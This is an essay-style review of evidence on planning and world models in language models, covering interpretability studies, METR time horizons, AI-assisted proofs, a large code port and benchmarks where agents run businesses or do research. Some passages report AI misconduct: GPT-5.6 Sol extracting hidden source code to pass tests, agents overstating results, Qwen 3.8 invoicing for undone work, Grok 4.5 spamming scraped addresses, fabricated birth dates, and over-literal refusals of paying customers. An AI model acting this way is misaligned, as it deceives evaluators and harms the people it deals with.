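Studies of openly available models suggest that larger networks plan ahead more. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, count a model as planning only if it represents a future word and that representation both causes the word to appear and shapes the words before it. For instance, a model planning to write "accountant" has to write "an" first rather than "a". In Qwen-3 models ranging from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, this ability increased with size, and models of 4 to 8 billion parameters had only the beginnings of it. In rhyming couplets, though, even the large models seldom planned far ahead.

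*Where's the Plan?* (2026) compared how well linear probes could predict the coming rhyme from the line break and from the first word of the next line. The line break's advantage grew from 0.11 in a 1-billion-parameter Gemma-3 model to 0.38 in a 27-billion-parameter one. These figures are weaker evidence of planning than Hanna and Ameisen's, because the line break comes immediately after the word that sets the rhyme, and a probe might be detecting the sound of that word rather than a choice of the next rhyming word.

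Small models also seem to do some planning. *What's the plan?* (2026) reports evidence of implicit planning across 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. It looked for both an earlier representation of the goal and words that help the model reach it.

All of this evidence concerns plans for a word or a line of text, which a model makes without writing them down. The planning tests described earlier required hundreds of actions, and the models that did well on them wrote long chains of reasoning first. Growth in hidden planning is encouraging for supporters of scaling, but it can't account for most of the improvement on those tests.

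### Language models as simulators

Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *From Word to World*, tested whether a language model can predict the results of actions well enough to stand in for an environment. They used text-based worlds, where a program normally describes a scene, an agent types an action, and the program describes what happens. The language model took the program's place. The experiment tested the model's behaviour, not the network's insides, but predicting what an action will do is what a world model is for.

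The researchers counted a prediction as correct only if it matched the program's response exactly. They also had agents carry out whole tasks in the simulated world and then replayed the same actions in the real environment. The consistency ratio is the success rate of the replayed actions divided by the agents' success rate when they worked there from the start.

| Environment | Claude Sonnet 4.5, three examples | Qwen2.5-7B, trained on the environment | Consistency ratio, trained Qwen |
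|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household tasks) | 77% | 99.9% | 0.96 |
| SciWorld (science experiments) | 73% | 98.6% | 0.91 |
| TextWorld (text adventures) | 49% | 70.6% | 0.92 |
| WebShop (online shopping) | 57% | 79.1% | 0.67 |

A small model trained on tens of thousands of recorded interactions learned to simulate simple households and laboratories very well. Its errors did not build up enough to ruin most tasks in these settings, which somewhat eases LeCun's concern about compounding errors. The online shop was harder to simulate, probably because a model cannot work out by reasoning which products a search will return.

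Without special training, the models did much worse, but exact matching understates how well they did. GPT-5's score in TextWorld rose from 9% to 44% after it saw three examples, and it probably learned a good deal about the expected wording as well as about the world. The results also don't show how the trained model makes its predictions. It could keep track of every object in the house or rely on local rules like Othello-GPT's, and researchers would have to examine its internals to find out.

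### How much of a world these models contain

In February 2025, Mitchell concluded that there was no strong evidence for abstract world models in LLMs. The later work weakens that conclusion but does not overturn it. There is now good evidence that Claude represents unspoken facts, combines them and prepares a few words ahead, and that changing those representations changes its answers. The claim that language models only piece together familiar sequences can no longer be defended as a general description. But these are fragments of a world model, each tested over a few steps, and the model uses them in some tasks but not in others.

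None of these experiments found a single, coherent model of the everyday world that an LLM uses whenever it plans. The most complete maps come from small networks that learned only one game or one city, where the researchers already knew the right answer. The taxi network shows that even a good map doesn't guarantee good navigation. Beckmann and colleagues found that it learned legal turns and a sense of direction before it could locate itself precisely. They suggest asking how well a network carries out each part of the job instead of whether it "has" a world model.

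The most useful next experiment on planning would apply this approach to a long task. For example, GPT-6 Astra's written notes describe the state of an unfamiliar game, but outsiders don't know what its network represents while it plays. Researchers could try changing the network's representation of one object's position without changing the notes or the picture. If the whole plan changed to match, that would be much stronger evidence of a working world model than a changed rhyme.

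## Long tasks whose results can be checked

The plans that researchers have traced inside networks cover a few words or a line of verse, but agents now finish projects that would take a person days or months. When a program or proof-checker verifies the result, people can hardly dispute that the agent succeeded, although they can still argue about how.

### METR's time horizon

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, measures agents by the length of task they can finish, where a task's length is the time it takes a person. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced this measure and called it the time horizon. An agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it should succeed half the time. The agent usually works several times faster than a person.

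METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sets out the procedure. METR pays skilled professionals, mostly programmers and security or machine-learning specialists, to attempt its tasks with the same instructions and tools as the agents. It takes the geometric mean of the times of those who succeed, and falls back on experts' estimates where it lacks reliable timings. Each agent then attempts every task six times, and METR fits a curve to the results. The curve has the form

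P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b),

where P is the probability of success, t is the task's length, h is the 50% time horizon and b determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The same curve gives an 80% time horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) cites METR estimates of about 55 minutes at 50% and 20 minutes at 80%. These imply a b of about 1.4, so the model would succeed at a 110-minute task about 28% of the time.

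Kwa and colleagues estimated the time horizon of OpenAI's o3 at about 110 minutes. They found that the time horizon of leading models had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019, and perhaps faster since 2024. They attributed this growth partly to models adapting better to their mistakes. Growth has been faster since their study.

| Model | Date of METR's estimate | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
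| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | April 2025 | 55 minutes* |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | December 2025 | about 5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | June 2026 | 11.3 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | November 2026 | about a working week |

\* As METR restated it in March 2026.

The last figure, 40 hours, comes from Faisal (2026), *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, which cites The Information and gives a doubling time of 3.6 months. That rate matches the table, where the rise from 55 minutes to 40 hours took under 20 months and amounts to between five and six doublings. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), who now works at METR, had guessed in January 2026 that the best model would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, with about a one-in-five chance of passing 40.

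### What the time horizon leaves out

The 2026 estimates are much less certain than the earlier ones because METR has few long tasks. In January METR (2026) expanded its collection from 170 tasks to 228, but only 31 of them take a person eight hours or more. Cotra adds that the human times for the long tasks are more often guesses. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. In March METR reported that correcting a single modelling mistake had cut recent estimates by up to 20%, and by May it was warning that its tasks could not reliably measure anything above 16 hours. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published METR's update in November as *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update added much longer tasks, though their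 lengths are again estimates.

Automatic scoring also gives models opportunities to cheat. When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol, the model sometimes exploited flaws in the tests, in one case by extracting hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR counts such attempts as failures, which gives the 11.3 hours in the table. Counting them as successes would give more than 270 hours. Finding those flaws probably took some planning too, but not the kind an employer would want.

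Increasing task length by the same factor does not always increase difficulty by the same amount. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on METR's 228 tasks and found that 30-minute tasks were hardly more difficult for the systems than 2-minute tasks. Extending the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. If anything, this makes the growth in time horizons since early 2025 more impressive than the growth just before it.

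A 50% chance of success is a low standard for anyone who wants to hand over a job. GPT-5's time horizon is 2 hours 17 minutes at a 50% success rate but only 25 minutes at 80%, according to tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*. METR does not publish a 99% time horizon, because measuring one would take many more tasks. Extending METR's curve to 99% would give GPT-5 a horizon of about half a minute, but that estimate depends almost entirely on the assumed shape of the curve.

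*Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) considers a simpler assumption, that an agent runs the same risk of failure in every minute of a task. This is the compounding-error formula with minutes in place of steps. It makes the 80% time horizon about a third of the 50% one. That ratio fits Claude 3.7 Sonnet well, but it implies an 80% horizon of 44 minutes for GPT-5, compared with the measured 25. The mismatch is probably because tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, METR found that GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

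Unlike most work, METR's tasks also come with complete instructions and require no knowledge of a project's history. METR compares its two-hour tasks to what a new employee could do in two hours, and someone who knew the project would be faster. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares METR-style estimates with data on real work inside two AI companies. He calculates that the estimated time horizons at 80% success are 33 times as long as the one OpenAI found internally and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam inferred the METR figures from the models' scores on other benchmarks, so the ratios are uncertain, but conversion error probably doesn't explain all of such a large gap.

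### Open mathematical problems

Mathematics has the strictest checks. Yates (2026) points out in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths* that if a proof passes in Lean, the language used for the planning estimates described earlier, people mainly need to confirm that it proves the intended theorem. If the problem is really open, the model also can't have copied a known solution. In October 2025 OpenAI announced that a model had solved ten problems from a list of problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Mentat's *The redemption proof* recounts how Thomas Bloom, who maintains the list, pointed out within days that the model had only found solutions already in print.

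First Proof, a test from February 2026, avoided this problem by using ten research questions whose solutions had never been online. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) presents an internal model's attempts at all ten. The company first said that six were probably right and later withdrew that claim for one of them, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Just Solved 5 of 10 'Impossible' Math Problems*.

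Three months later, an unreleased OpenAI model disproved a conjecture that Erdős had made in 1946 about how many pairs among n points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. Erdős thought that the largest possible number of pairs grows only slightly faster than n, so that for any exponent above 1, such as 1.01, it eventually stays below n to that power. The model proved that this fails for some exponent above 1. Nine outside mathematicians, including Bloom, verified the argument. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* cites the result as an autonomous contribution to research, which suggests that the model came up with the idea itself, while people posed the question and checked the proof.

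One success doesn't show how often the model fails. In the summer, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented new results on ten more problems. An internal version of Astra found the arguments, people used the model to turn them into manuscripts, and the model then wrote Lean proofs. OpenAI estimated that the tokens needed to find the solutions cost roughly $2,000 in total. The programmer Willison (2026) remarked that OpenAI hadn't reported how many problems it had spent money on without solving them. First Proof gives a better idea of the failure rate because the organisers chose its ten problems in advance, so the failures count too.

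On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. This 1859 conjecture limits how far the number of primes below a given size can differ from a standard estimate. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, probably more than people have ever written (Williams, 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*). Independent mathematicians ran it through several proof-checkers and confirmed it the next day.

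Human guidance mattered more here than for the unit distance problem. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports that Alpöge chose the direction of the search, starting in an easier setting and then moving to one where he hoped to combine two ideas. He credits Claude with a key suggestion near the end. The result therefore doesn't show that Claude could have planned the whole search itself.

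Nobody has yet written a version of the proof that people can follow. Romero (2026) reports in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* that Alpöge's attempt ran to more than 250,000 pages, and that Alpöge called it an "unreadable travesty of slop". Avigad's marks of understanding a proof include being able to outline its strategy, which this attempt does not do. The proof is overwhelming evidence of Claude's competence, but it is harder to judge how well Claude understands why the argument works.

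### Rewriting a large program

Software has weaker checks, since a program can pass all its tests and still be wrong. Rewriting a program in another language is the best case, because the old version shows what the new one should do.

In 2026 Jarred Sumner used Claude to move Bun, a popular tool for running JavaScript programs, from the programming language Zig to Rust. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes porting about 535,000 lines in 11 days, with Sumner as the only engineer supervising. Sumner works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, and he used a pre-release version of Fable 5 for much of the work. Bun's large existing test suite was mostly in TypeScript, so the same tests could run on both versions.

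*Anthropic RUSTed the BUN*, an outside analysis by kiriz, reconstructs the work from its 6,755 saved changes. At first the agent wrote Rust without trying to compile it, saving a change about every nine seconds. It then revised the code in separate rounds, looking for particular kinds of error, removing passages that bypass Rust's safety checks, and making repairs until the benchmarks passed.

The new version works well enough for Anthropic to use it in Claude Code, its programming agent. Sumner writes that startup got 10% faster on Linux but that otherwise "barely anyone noticed". Willison looked inside his copy of Claude Code and found convincing signs that it was running the Rust version.

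The port was a big project, but it does not quite fit METR's definition of a long task. METR would not count a thousand one-hour maths problems as a 1,000-hour task, because a thousand people could do them at once. Much of a port can be divided file by file in the same way. Making the translated files work together is harder to divide, and the agent had to find and correct its own errors there. The old program still supplied the overall design, so the port is better evidence that agents can persist through setbacks than that they can plan a large program from scratch.

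### What a checker adds

Many attempts and a good checker can make an unreliable model look very capable. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of proving a theorem on each attempt. In 300 independent attempts, it has a 95% chance of producing at least one correct proof, and the proof checker Lean can separate that proof from the failures. Without a checker, the user would have 300 attempted proofs, about three of them correct, and no easy way to tell which.

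Checking the intermediate steps helps even more. Suppose that a proof needs 1,000 smaller results, and the model has a 10% chance of proving each one per attempt. It would practically never write the whole proof correctly in one go. If a program checks each result separately, the model needs about ten attempts at each, or 10,000 in all, which is feasible. A model that makes frequent mistakes could produce millions of correct lines this way.

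But Lean can't choose which smaller results to prove. It can confirm that a statement is true, but not that proving it would help prove the theorem, and there are far too many true statements to try them all. Alpöge and Claude chose the smaller results together for the Riemann hypothesis, while the OpenAI model seems to have chosen them alone for the 1946 unit distance conjecture. The unit distance conjecture is therefore better evidence of planning, even though the Riemann hypothesis is more famous.

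Repeated attempts also don't help much with problems that a model fails every time, like a third of the two-hour tasks METR gave GPT-5. METR's time horizons measure success per attempt, counting all six runs of each task rather than only the best. Retrying across runs therefore can't explain the growth from 55 minutes to a working week, though retries within a run could contribute.

If the problems were open, a model could not have recalled any of the new proofs whole from its training data. It may still have assembled them from known techniques, but mathematicians do that too.

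Checkers also help during training. Epoch AI found that progress had sped up mainly in programming and mathematics, where developers can use automatically checked answers for reinforcement learning. A model that can spend days on a proof may therefore have had far more useful practice at proofs than at work that nobody can score.

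## Open-ended work without a ready check

Most jobs have nothing like a proof-checker. The goal may be vague, a mistake may take months to show, and success usually depends on other people. Researchers have tested agents on such work by giving them businesses to run, professionals' assignments and unanswered research questions. Agents have done much worse at these than at proofs and program rewrites, though most people would probably have failed some of the tests too.

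### Fifteen real businesses

The newest of these tests is *Make Me a Million-Bench*, or MMM-Bench, released on 5 December 2026 by Andon Labs, a company that studies AI agents by letting them run businesses. Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each thought up five businesses and ran them for 77 hours, with $1,000 per business. All 15 lost money, even without counting the cost of running the models.

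| Model | Sales | Revenue | Average loss per business | Smallest and largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $0 | $89 | $18 and $254 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $698 | $203 | $95 and $503 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $128 | $256 | $130 and $311 |

In *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026), each business had a bank account, a debit card, web hosting and email. The agents were not allowed to sell by contacting strangers. They had to deliver within 24 hours, make refunds easy and offer something a customer couldn't get by asking a chatbot.

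Astra came first without selling anything. Andon Labs remarked that it won by "calculating that doing nothing was the most profitable strategy". According to 新智元's *AI开15家真公司77小时12单无一盈利* (2026), a Chinese news report, the company thought Astra based this conclusion more on pessimism than on data. Despite this conclusion, Astra spent an average of $65 per business on advertising, so an entrant that spent nothing would have beaten all three models.

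Fable made most of the sales. It brought in the most from same-day funeral programmes ($338 from two sales) and energy-code reports for builders ($316). The funeral business also had the largest loss of the 15 businesses.

The results include no human entrant. The closest human baseline is the share of ad clicks that led to a purchase, which was 1.7% for Fable and is about 4% for a typical shop run by people. At 4%, the same clicks would have given Fable about 26 sales instead of 11. At the same average sale value, its five businesses would have taken in about $1,640 and spent about $1,710, still a small loss. An ordinary person under the same rules might have lost money too, especially since the 4% presumably includes shops with reviews and regular customers.

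In 77 hours, an agent can show that it can set up a website, take a payment and fulfil an order. It has no time to build a reputation or win repeat customers, and little time to try a second idea if the first fails. A short test also favours caution, because the costs of starting a business come before the income. MMM-Bench is decent evidence that these models can't make a new business profitable within days, but it provides almost no evidence about how they would plan one over a year.

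Earlier models had done no better. In Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), seven of them each got $300 and a computer for 72 hours. They earned nothing, and almost all chose to sleep for most of the time. Bottleneck Labs' *GPT 5.6 Sol Ran a Real Business* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol had previously run an existing iPhone app for 24 hours. It made several legitimate improvements to the code but spent most of the day looking for a way to reach customers. The app gained five users and no revenue.

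### Businesses that ran for longer

Andon Labs has also left agents in charge for months. In Stockholm, it leased a café and gave an agent called Mona a budget and full authority over operations. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026) was enthusiastic in May, but ZenML's *Real-World AI Agent Deployment and Long-Horizon Behavioral Evaluation* reports that Gemini lost $6,000 running the café before a GPT model replaced it. New cafés often lose money even when they're busy, so the loss is hard to interpret without knowing how a human manager would have done.

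The company's vending machine at Anthropic's San Francisco office has done better. Its co-founder Lukas Petersson told Fortune (2026) that after six months the machine was doing so well that it was a bit boring, and that after a year he didn't think humans could do much better. Petersson has an interest in saying so, and an office vending machine is a simple business with steady customers.

His company's simulated version is harsher, with dishonest suppliers, failed deliveries and customers who want refunds. GPT-6 Astra leads the table in Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, ending a simulated year with about $15,500 on average. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* page cites Andon Labs' estimate that a strong human strategy could reach about $63,000. That figure doesn't come from actual play, so the fourfold gap is only a rough guide.

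### A simulated company

The most detailed simulation, *CEO-Bench* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026), from Princeton University, puts an agent in charge of NovaMind, a fictional company that sells software by subscription. The agent starts with $1 million and no customers, and its score is the cash it holds after 500 simulated days. If the cash falls below zero, the run ends in bankruptcy. The agent sets prices, buys advertising, pays for research and negotiates with large customers, mostly by writing programs that use the company's databases.

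The agent can't see how satisfied its customers are or how much they would pay, so it has to infer both from cancellations and complaints. Money spent on development earns nothing for weeks. Competitors keep raising the quality customers expect, and tastes change, so a strategy that worked in the first hundred days may stop working.

Chen and colleagues published the first results in June 2026 and later revised them. The first set covered 14 models, according to The Decoder's *Only three AI models finished above starting capital*, and the revised set covers 16. Each model had three runs, and the table shows its best run.

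| Entrant | First version | Revised version | Bankrupt runs, revised version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based program | $15.8 million | $15.8 million | – |
| Claude Fable 5 | $47.2 million | $12.6 million | 1 of 3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | – | $11.3 million | 2 of 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $27.8 million | $2.4 million | 1 of 3 |
| GPT-5.5 | $21.3 million | $33,000 | 2 of 3 |

In both versions, only three models finished above their starting capital. The widely reported figure of $47 million for Fable 5 is out of date, and it was doubtful from the start because one of Fable's three runs ended early when the model refused to continue, and Opus 4.8 answered some of the requests in the other two. The rule-based program scored the same in both versions while GPT-5.5 lost nearly everything, which suggests that a model's result depends heavily on luck or on the harness. In a separate comparison, Fable 5 and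 GPT-5.6 Sol acted less often and earned less when they worked through their developers' own programming tools. Even with everything held fixed, GPT-5.6 Sol made its $11.3 million in one run and went bankrupt around day 190 in the other two.

The rule-based program doesn't use a language model. It keeps prices fixed, concentrates advertising and development on a few groups of customers, and buys computing capacity according to recent use. It beat every model in the revised version. However, Chen and colleagues searched through a range of settings for this program and reported the best, whereas each model had to find a strategy while running the company. The comparison shows that a simple strategy could earn more than any model did, but not that a fixed rule would do as well in a market it hadn't been tuned on.

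The better models did plan. Opus 4.8 used past renewals to estimate which customers would leave, and Fable 5 forecast its cash under several scenarios and was still revising its plan in the last weeks. Both predicted their cash four weeks ahead much more accurately than weak models did. But they struggled to keep acting well on what they knew for 500 days. In its best run, Opus 4.8 had lost all its customers by the middle of the simulation. When only cash counts, letting the company decline makes sense shortly before the end, but it makes little sense with half the simulation left.

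Chen and colleagues roughly estimate that a perfect strategy could reach $2.2 billion. Nothing has come near that, including the rule-based program, and the paper lists no human score.

### Professional assignments

Most employees of businesses work on assignments that somebody else has chosen. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, collected 1,490 such assignments from more than 250 professionals in 55 industries. They include legal filings, financial models and designs for manufactured parts, and would take a person hours to weeks to complete.

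PYMNTS's *AI Agents Fail 3 Out of 4 Real Job Tasks* (2026) reports that the best system, GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's Codex harness, completed 26.2% of the tasks. On the hardest tier it completed 8.6%, and the average for all systems was 2.6%. Claude Opus 4.7 failed every task in that tier. One configuration used $630 of computing power and passed only 2.9%, so more computing at answer time was not enough.

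The scoring gave no credit for a nearly finished job. On assignments with ten parts, a system that got each part right 87% of the time would pass only about a quarter of them. This standard is reasonable for a legal filing, but a system could score 26% while getting most of the work right.

GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 are also spring models, and both scored almost zero on the ARC-AGI-3 games before their successors mastered them. The newest models would probably do better on the Berkeley assignments too. But Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that Epoch AI tried six of them on its own work and none met the standard it expects of an employee.

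### Research as a task

AI research matters more to this question than most jobs do, because supporters of scaling expect models to take over that research and then improve themselves. Much of the work is easy to check, such as making a network train faster, but there is no ready check for choosing what to investigate or recognising that an approach has failed.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One paper was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when a model's input data no longer resembles its training data. Claude had six days, $3,000 for its own running costs and further credit for experiments. The papers' authors then reviewed its work on the conference's six-point scale.

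The reviewers scored the two papers 2 and 1, both clear rejections. David Africa, who reviewed the paper on personas, called the experiments and methods "bizarre" and thought the results came from choices made after the fact. Viet Nguyen objected that the other agent had concluded that no useful signal existed after trying a few without success, which Nguyen called a "proof by example" fallacy. Both reviewers also found the papers very hard to read.

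The agents handled the engineering well. They ran hundreds of experiments, repaired rented computers that kept crashing, and solved every technical problem except one bug in the harness. Nine of the 11 collaborators who made predictions had expected the agents to get stuck in a loop of errors. The reviewers also thought the agents' first hypotheses resembled the reviewers' own initial ideas.

The reviewers knew an AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the questions in their own way, so they may have been biased. The agents also had only six days, while the original authors took months, and few people could produce an acceptable conference paper in six days. But each agent left more than half of its running budget unspent, so a shortage of resources doesn't explain the result well. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex and saw nearly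 all the same failures.

Epoch AI asked agents to invent a training technique as good as one in a recent paper they had not seen. In that technique, a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. The result could be measured, but the agents were free to choose their method. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports that the best attempt achieved 15% of the human technique's gain, despite thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, and that the agents habitually overstated their results. Two newer models did better, but they already knew of the technique.

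The 15% was measured against a successful paper, which is a high standard. Most ideas that human researchers try also fail, and a typical researcher with the same budget might not have reached 15%. The result still counts against the strongest claims about automated research, since a model that could replace a laboratory's best people would have to produce such successes fairly often.

### The Marcus and Brundage bet

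At the end of 2024, Gary Marcus made a bet on a similar question with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. The bet covers ten tasks that AI might perform by the end of 2027. If judges decide that AI can do at least eight, Marcus will give $2,000 to charity. Otherwise Brundage will give $20,000. At those odds, Brundage needed to be about 91% confident of winning for the bet to be worth making.

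The bet is still open. Of its tasks, models are probably closest to learning almost any new video game within hours and translating mathematical proofs from ordinary language into a form that a program can check. GPT-6 Astra's success on ARC-AGI-3 helps Brundage's case on the video game task, although small grid puzzles cover far less than "almost any" video game. Models have also written Lean proofs of major new results, but the task requires them to handle arbitrary proofs from the literature, and the judges may want to see that demonstrated.

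A third task is to write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description in ordinary language. The Bun port was far longer, but it copied an existing program and an expert directed the work. Other tasks include following the plot of a new film and writing legal briefs without inventing cases.

Three of the ten tasks are to produce a Pulitzer-calibre book, an Oscar-calibre screenplay and a Nobel-calibre discovery with little or no human help. Brundage can still win if AI fails two of these, but not if it fails all three. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis probably does not qualify because Alpöge guided it. The disproof of Erdős's unit distance conjecture involved less human help, but the judges would have to decide whether it changed how mathematicians think. The outcome may therefore depend on taste, so the bet is a poor measure of planning or understanding, though it is a fair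 test of Marcus's and Brundage's forecasts.

### Why the agents failed

The experimenters' restrictions explain some of the failures. In MMM-Bench the agents had three days and could not approach customers directly. Astra refused to accept websites' terms of service on a business's behalf and asked for human help 21 times, and Fable would not enter a false date of birth. These refusals may reflect the developers' safety training more than any weakness in planning. But they weren't decisive, since Neon did more without help, twice made up a date of birth, and still finished last.

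Lost memory is another possible cause. At the start of each simulated week, the CEO-Bench harness deletes the record of the agent's actions, leaving only the agent's instructions and its own notes. A human manager would remember much more. Opus 4.8 may have had a similar problem during its six days of research, when it stopped following instructions about how long to explore and how often to ask for reviews. Both of its papers also ran onto a tenth page when the limit was nine, which would have been enough for the conference to reject them unread. These failures would matter to an employer whatever their cause, but better memory might fix them, so they are weak evidence about understanding.

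Astra seems to have misread the goal of MMM-Bench's 24-hour delivery rule. Faisal reports that it took the rule so literally that it turned away paying customers, in one case even though a Santa actor was available in time. Someone who understood that the rule was meant to make delivery quick would have taken that order. This points to weak understanding in the competence sense, but it is one model's mistake in one experiment.

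Several agents were poor at predicting how people would behave. After email providers blocked its messages, Qwen 3.8 sent strangers invoices for more than $12,000 of work that it hadn't done. Bottleneck Labs cancelled them immediately, so we don't know whether anyone would have paid. Grok 4.5 collected about 780 job seekers' addresses from an online forum and sent them so much spam that one complained in public. The instruction to "make as much money as possible" encouraged such behavior, and dishonesty isn't the same as a lack of understanding, but a competent fraudster would have expected the complaints. An earlier vending agent instead trusted people too much. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) recalls that Wall Street Journal reporters talked it into giving away its entire stock.

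Poor judgement of risk is the best evidence of weak planning. Astra gave up on selling with most of its capital unspent, while Fable kept paying for advertisements that cost more than they earned. In the research test, one agent set aside 42 hours to explore approaches but settled on one after five. Both agents dropped their most ambitious ideas within ten hours because of small experiments that couldn't have shown whether the ideas would work.

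The agents also had good reason to reconsider their plan. They asked other AI systems to review their drafts, and these reviews identified many of the faults that the human experts later found. Kirgis and colleagues point out that the AI reviewers might reject every paper, since there was no good paper to test them on. Still, the specific criticisms were often right. The agents had the time and money to change their plan, but they kept to it and responded mostly by adding caveats and narrowing their claims.

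## Whether scale is the cause: comparison with other designs

Developers whose agents fail at open-ended work can scale them up further or build something else. The right choice depends partly on what produced the gains so far. Those gains could have come from larger pretraining runs, more reinforcement learning on reasoning, more computation while answering or a better harness, and most new models change several of these at once.

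### Separating the causes

The effect of size is the easiest to see, because some developers release the same model in several sizes. *Plan-Bench* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 28 models on 699 questions about pictures of physical scenes, such as how to rearrange objects or plan a route. Within the Qwen3.5 family, accuracy rose from 20.2% with 2 billion parameters to 43.2% with 4 billion, 49.2% with 9 billion and 55.9% with 27 billion. Size helped, though most of the gain came from the first doubling.

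Model generation also made a large difference. A Qwen model with 30 billion parameters scored 20.0%, and its successor with 35 billion scored 49.5%. Better data and more training on reasoning are the likely reasons, but this comparison can't separate their effects.

DeepSeek ran the cleanest public test of reinforcement learning in January 2025. It took a finished base model and trained it only by rewarding right answers, without showing it any worked solutions. The model's success rate on the 2024 AIME, a school mathematics contest, rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. The model also learned to write much longer answers, so part of the gain came from extra computation while answering, but the training taught it to use that computation.

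OpenAI's releases that winter had similar results. GPT-4.5, its largest model at the time, had no special training in reasoning. It solved 36.7% of the same contest's questions, up from 9.3% for GPT-4o. The reasoning model o3-mini, which was presumably much smaller than GPT-4.5, solved 87.3%.

Researchers disagree about what reinforcement learning adds. Yang Yue and colleagues at Tsinghua University found in 2025 that base models solved as many problems as their reasoning versions, and often more, when both had hundreds of attempts at each problem. A model that solves a problem only 2% of the time will very probably solve it at least once in that many attempts, so training that raises the rate to 95% may add no new ability. Researchers at NVIDIA replied that much longer training did produce solutions to some problems that the base model had failed on every attempt.

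I don't think the sceptical result matters much for planning, even if it is right. If a task needs ten successful steps in a row, a model with a 2% chance of success at each step will almost never complete it, but a model with a 95% chance will complete it about 60% of the time.

Models sometimes waste extra computation when answering. Chollet and colleagues describe an ARC-AGI-1 puzzle that Gemini 3 Pro solved with 96 tokens of reasoning and Gemini 3 Deep Think with 138,000. On harder puzzles, extra computation can help a lot. A harness from the company Poetiq raised Gemini 3 Pro's score on ARC-AGI-2 from 31% to 54%, while the cost per puzzle rose from $0.81 to $31. According to The Decoder, Poetiq's system has the model write a program for each puzzle, runs it, repairs the errors and combines several attempts. Measuring how much of the gain came from this method would require spending $31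 per puzzle on the plain model too.

More elaborate harnesses do not always improve results. Tufa Labs won the first ARC-AGI-3 milestone prize in June 2026 with an open 27-billion-parameter model that played by writing and running Python. ARC Prize reports that the team credited its gains to better base models and image input, and found that hand-made tools made the model perform worse. The third-placed team got its best run with all of its extra machinery switched off. Memory does help, as the large gap between GPT-6 Astra's two scores on the same games showed.

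Nobody outside the companies can do this kind of accounting for the leading models, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't publish parameter counts or the computing power used in each stage of training. The jump from GPT-5.6 Sol to Astra could have come from a bigger network, more reinforcement learning or practice on similar games. My best guess is that reinforcement learning has contributed more than size since 2024, but the companies have applied it to models that were already very large.

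### Very small models

Scale does not seem essential for solving abstract puzzles, since a tiny network can solve some of them. The Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), which Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau published in 2025, has only 7 million parameters. It starts with a rough answer and a scratchpad of numbers. It updates the scratchpad several times using the puzzle and the current answer, then revises the answer, and repeats this for up to 16 rounds. TRM scored 45% on the ARC-AGI-1 puzzle benchmark, where GPT-4o had scored 5%.

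| System | Parameters | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CompressARC (2025) | 76,000 | 20% | 4% |
| TRM (2025) | 7 million | 45% | 8% |
| Model trained from scratch (2026) | 76 million | – | 35.7%* |
| NVARC, 2025 contest winner | 4 billion | – | 24.0% |
| Frieder's system (2026) | 176 billion before compression | – | 87.2%* |
| Fields Model, 2026 contest winner | – | – | 91.3% |
| GPT-6.2 (2026) | undisclosed | 98.5% | 95.8% |

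\* Public leaderboard. The scores come from several sets of puzzles, so small differences mean little.

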